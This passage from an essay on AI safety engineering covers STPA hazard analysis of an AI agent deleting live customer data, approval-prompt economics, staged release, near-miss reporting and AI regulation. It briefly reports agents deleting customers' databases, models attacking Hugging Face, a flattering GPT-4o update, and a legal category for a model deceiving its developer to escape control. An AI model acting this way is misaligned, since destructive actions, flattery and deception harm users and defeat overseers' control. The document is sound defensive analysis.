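2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back.
3. List the commands that would be unsafe, and when.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.
5. Write constraints that prevent it.

Suppose a hosting company is about to let customers' AI agents use its API, as PocketOS's agent did. The loss would be a customer's data, and the hazard is that live data can disappear permanently when no authorised person has decided to delete it.

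In the drawing, a developer instructs the agent, the agent sends the API a command with a token, and the API controls the storage system. Information about what the storage holds should travel back to the developer. In a second route, the customer deletes data through the company's website.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, list four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to deleting a storage volume, they give:

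| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| A required command is missing | The agent keeps data that a customer has asked it to erase |
| The command is wrong | The agent deletes a volume that holds live data |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent deletes the old volume before it has finished copying the data |
| The command stops too soon or continues too long | A clean-up of test volumes continues into live ones |

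The event in the second row could happen in several ways. The agent might guess wrongly which environment the volume belongs to, and the API might not show it. The token might allow more than its owner realises, as PocketOS's did. Deleting the volume might also delete the backups.

These causes lead to four constraints:

- The API must not permanently delete live data until an authorised person confirms through a channel the agent can't use.
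- Every deletion must stay reversible for a set time, and a person must hear about it immediately.
- Backups must survive the deletion of the original.
- A token made for one job must not work for another.

The analysis would probably have found Railway's missing check, because the drawing shows two routes to the same deletion, only one of which had a delay. But the team would have had to include the API route, which Abdelwahab calls a "legacy endpoint", and old routes are easy to forget. Railway might also have found the gap and left it because it considered its customers' scripts reliable. The gap is also easier to find today, because anyone working through this example already knows which check was missing.

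### Does hazard analysis find real flaws?

A test is fairer when the analysts don't already know the answer. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes workshops in which staff of the US nuclear regulator applied STPA to two real systems from the nuclear industry. They worked in groups of two to eight and did not know that professional teams had overlooked flaws in both systems. Every group found real flaws, and groups of four or more gave the most consistent results.

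This is good evidence that beginners can use the method, at least when an expert can answer their questions. It is weaker evidence that STPA beats other methods, since no group tried another method on the same systems. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues analysed a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher used STPA and another used failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA), which works upwards from individual components. The overall results were similar. STPA gave more detailed causes, but FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed. This conflicts with the handbook's claim that, in the comparisons it cites, STPA found everything the older methods did.

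Neither method found a hazard from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this was because the system involved too little human input, but it relied on a driver to respond to a warning. Anyone using STPA to look for missing human oversight should therefore include the person in the system diagram and ask what they can see, know and do.

A delay before an automated change helps only if someone knows the change is coming. In 2021 an automatic tool at Google received wrong data about how much computing capacity an important service was using, and calculated a new limit that was far too low. Google held the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but the system never notified anyone, and the change caused a major outage when it took effect. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions has the same weakness if the customer doesn't know that a deletion is pending.

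Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that STPA has since revealed hundreds of possible failures in Google's systems, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, writes that using it during design prevented major incidents at the company, though nobody can check how many of the possible failures would have happened.

The method has only recently been applied to the most advanced AI, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). Language models could do some of the work, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that such a tool has its own hazards, such as issuing a report with unresolved errors.

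*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) adapts STPA to AI agents and turns the results into four kinds of rule. Software outside the agent blocks some actions, requires others, allows safe ones without asking, and sends uncertain or high-stakes ones to the user. The paper tests this only on a formal model of a calendar agent. To apply the last kind of rule, designers must decide which actions are worth a person's time.

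### When to ask a person

A simple calculation can help. Suppose an action has a probability p of being harmful, and the harm would cost L. If nobody checks it, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer who catches a share d of harmful actions prevents an expected loss of p × L × d, and the review costs c. Asking is worthwhile when:

p × L × d > c

If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss, the expected loss is $10. A 30-second review at $100 an hour costs $0.83, so the agent should ask for approval only if the reviewer catches more than about 8.3% of harmful actions. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, reviewers caught 13.6% overall, which would make each review worth $1.36. After 50 or more prompts, they caught roughly 5%, which would make a review worth about $0.50, less than it costs.

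These figures are linked, however. Someone who catches only 5% may be clicking "approve" after two seconds, and that much of their time costs less than six cents. Each prompt still looks worthwhile on its own, so a company could conclude that its agent should ask about almost everything.

The reviewer's catch rate, d, can fall as the number of prompts grows. If a reviewer sees ten of these actions in a day, each with an expected loss of $10, and catches 13.6%, the ten prompts prevent an expected loss of $13.60. If the system also prompts for 90 safer actions, each with an expected loss of $1, and the catch rate falls to 5% for all of them, the 100 prompts together prevent only $9.50. In that case, asking more often gives less protection, even if the reviewer's time is free.

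The rule also leaves a good deal out:

- Catastrophic losses: a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of $100,000, but few companies could survive the first.
- Losses without a price: in Doshi and colleagues' example, a calendar agent moves a meeting and tells the user's colleagues about an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease.
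- Unknown probabilities: before release, p may be little more than a guess, and an attacker can raise it deliberately.
- Who pays: the developer spends the 30 seconds, while the developer's customers may bear the loss.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI. It objects in general to defining safety as a low probability, because a single number can hide the particular situations a designer should have prevented. The objection is strong where people could die or a loss would be permanent. In those cases, always requiring confirmation is safer than calculating whether to require it, as with the codes for nuclear weapons. For everyday decisions about confirmation prompts, a rough estimate is still better than none.

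It also makes sense to reduce the possible loss, L, before asking anyone. If a reliable backup cuts L from $100,000 to $1,000, the value of a prompt falls from $1.36 to just over a cent.

### Staged release

A company can estimate p better through a staged release, in which it gives a small group access, watches what happens, and widens access only if the results meet conditions it set beforehand. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four sizes between February and November and looking for signs of misuse along the way.

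For the database agent, the conditions might be:

| Stage | Users | Condition for widening access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employees, working on copies of data | 3,000 tasks, and an explanation for every unwanted deletion |
| 2 | 200 customers, with confirmed and reversible deletions | 30,000 tasks with no unwanted deletion attempted, and reviewers who catch most planted errors |
| 3 | Everyone | Return to stage 2 after any serious unexplained deletion |

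A short test can miss a rare error. If an agent attempts a wrong deletion on average once in 10,000 tasks, the chance of seeing at least one is 26% in a test of 3,000 tasks and 95% in a test of 30,000.

A small trial can still do serious harm, as Uber's did when a test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Early users may also be more careful than later ones. They may even like a product that is bad for them, as the people who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did.

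Staging also can't protect against changes that come after the last stage, such as agents starting to use Railway's API. A company should therefore go back to a smaller stage when a product gets a new kind of user or a new power, not only when it releases a new version.

### Reporting near misses

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

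The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and dangerous situations to NASA, which removes the names and passes on warnings. The FAA generally doesn't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots would be less likely to report their mistakes directly to the FAA, because it can suspend their licences.

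The near-miss reporting system was itself added after a disaster. It has collected more than two million reports, which can reveal a danger but not how common it is, since people choose what to report.

AI companies have no equivalent, and the legal duties in force in late 2026 mostly concern harm that has already happened:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely.
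- The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The Act defines these by the harm they lead to, so a near miss doesn't count.

A New York law with a 72-hour deadline is due to take effect in January 2027. The deletion of PocketOS's data would not have met California's definition, because nobody was hurt and the loss was far from catastrophic.

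Some evidence suggests that sharing such failures would help. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to find incidents of its own. But publicity alone isn't enough. After Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, Railway left its API unchanged, and nine months later PocketOS lost its data. A warning is more useful if it names the missing safeguard and reaches someone whose job is to check for the same gap.

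### Requiring oversight in advance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and welfare decisions, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

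The Act would also have done little for the 20 systems in this comparison. It exempts military systems and leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own regulators, and its list of high-risk uses does not include content moderation, general chatbots or coding agents as such. It is aimed more at systems like the Polish job centres' algorithm.

In the United States, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

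The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone knows what the auditors must check. An auditor could catch the gap that let OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face if the standards include live monitoring of risky tests, but the audit may add little if they require only a written policy. The six companies do not include smaller ones such as Replit and Railway.

The main objection to rules like these is that lawmakers may require the wrong safeguard before anyone knows which one works. If a regulator had ordered carmakers in 2015 to check that drivers kept their hands on the wheel, Tesla's torque sensor would have complied and the hands-free Super Cruise would have been illegal. Similarly, a law requiring an approval prompt for every action of an AI agent could have made it harder to replace prompts with something better. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight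 can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

A rule can require a result and leave the method open. A regulator could demand that a car detect a driver who looks away for too long, or that a company show what share of planted errors its reviewers catch. Companies could then change the safeguard as they learned more, and the rule would still apply. Delaying a rule also has drawbacks, as the lack of a US standard for attention monitoring shows.

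However, a required result is only as reliable as the test that produces it, as Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions to MCAS showed. An independent tester needs to run it with ordinary users under realistic conditions.
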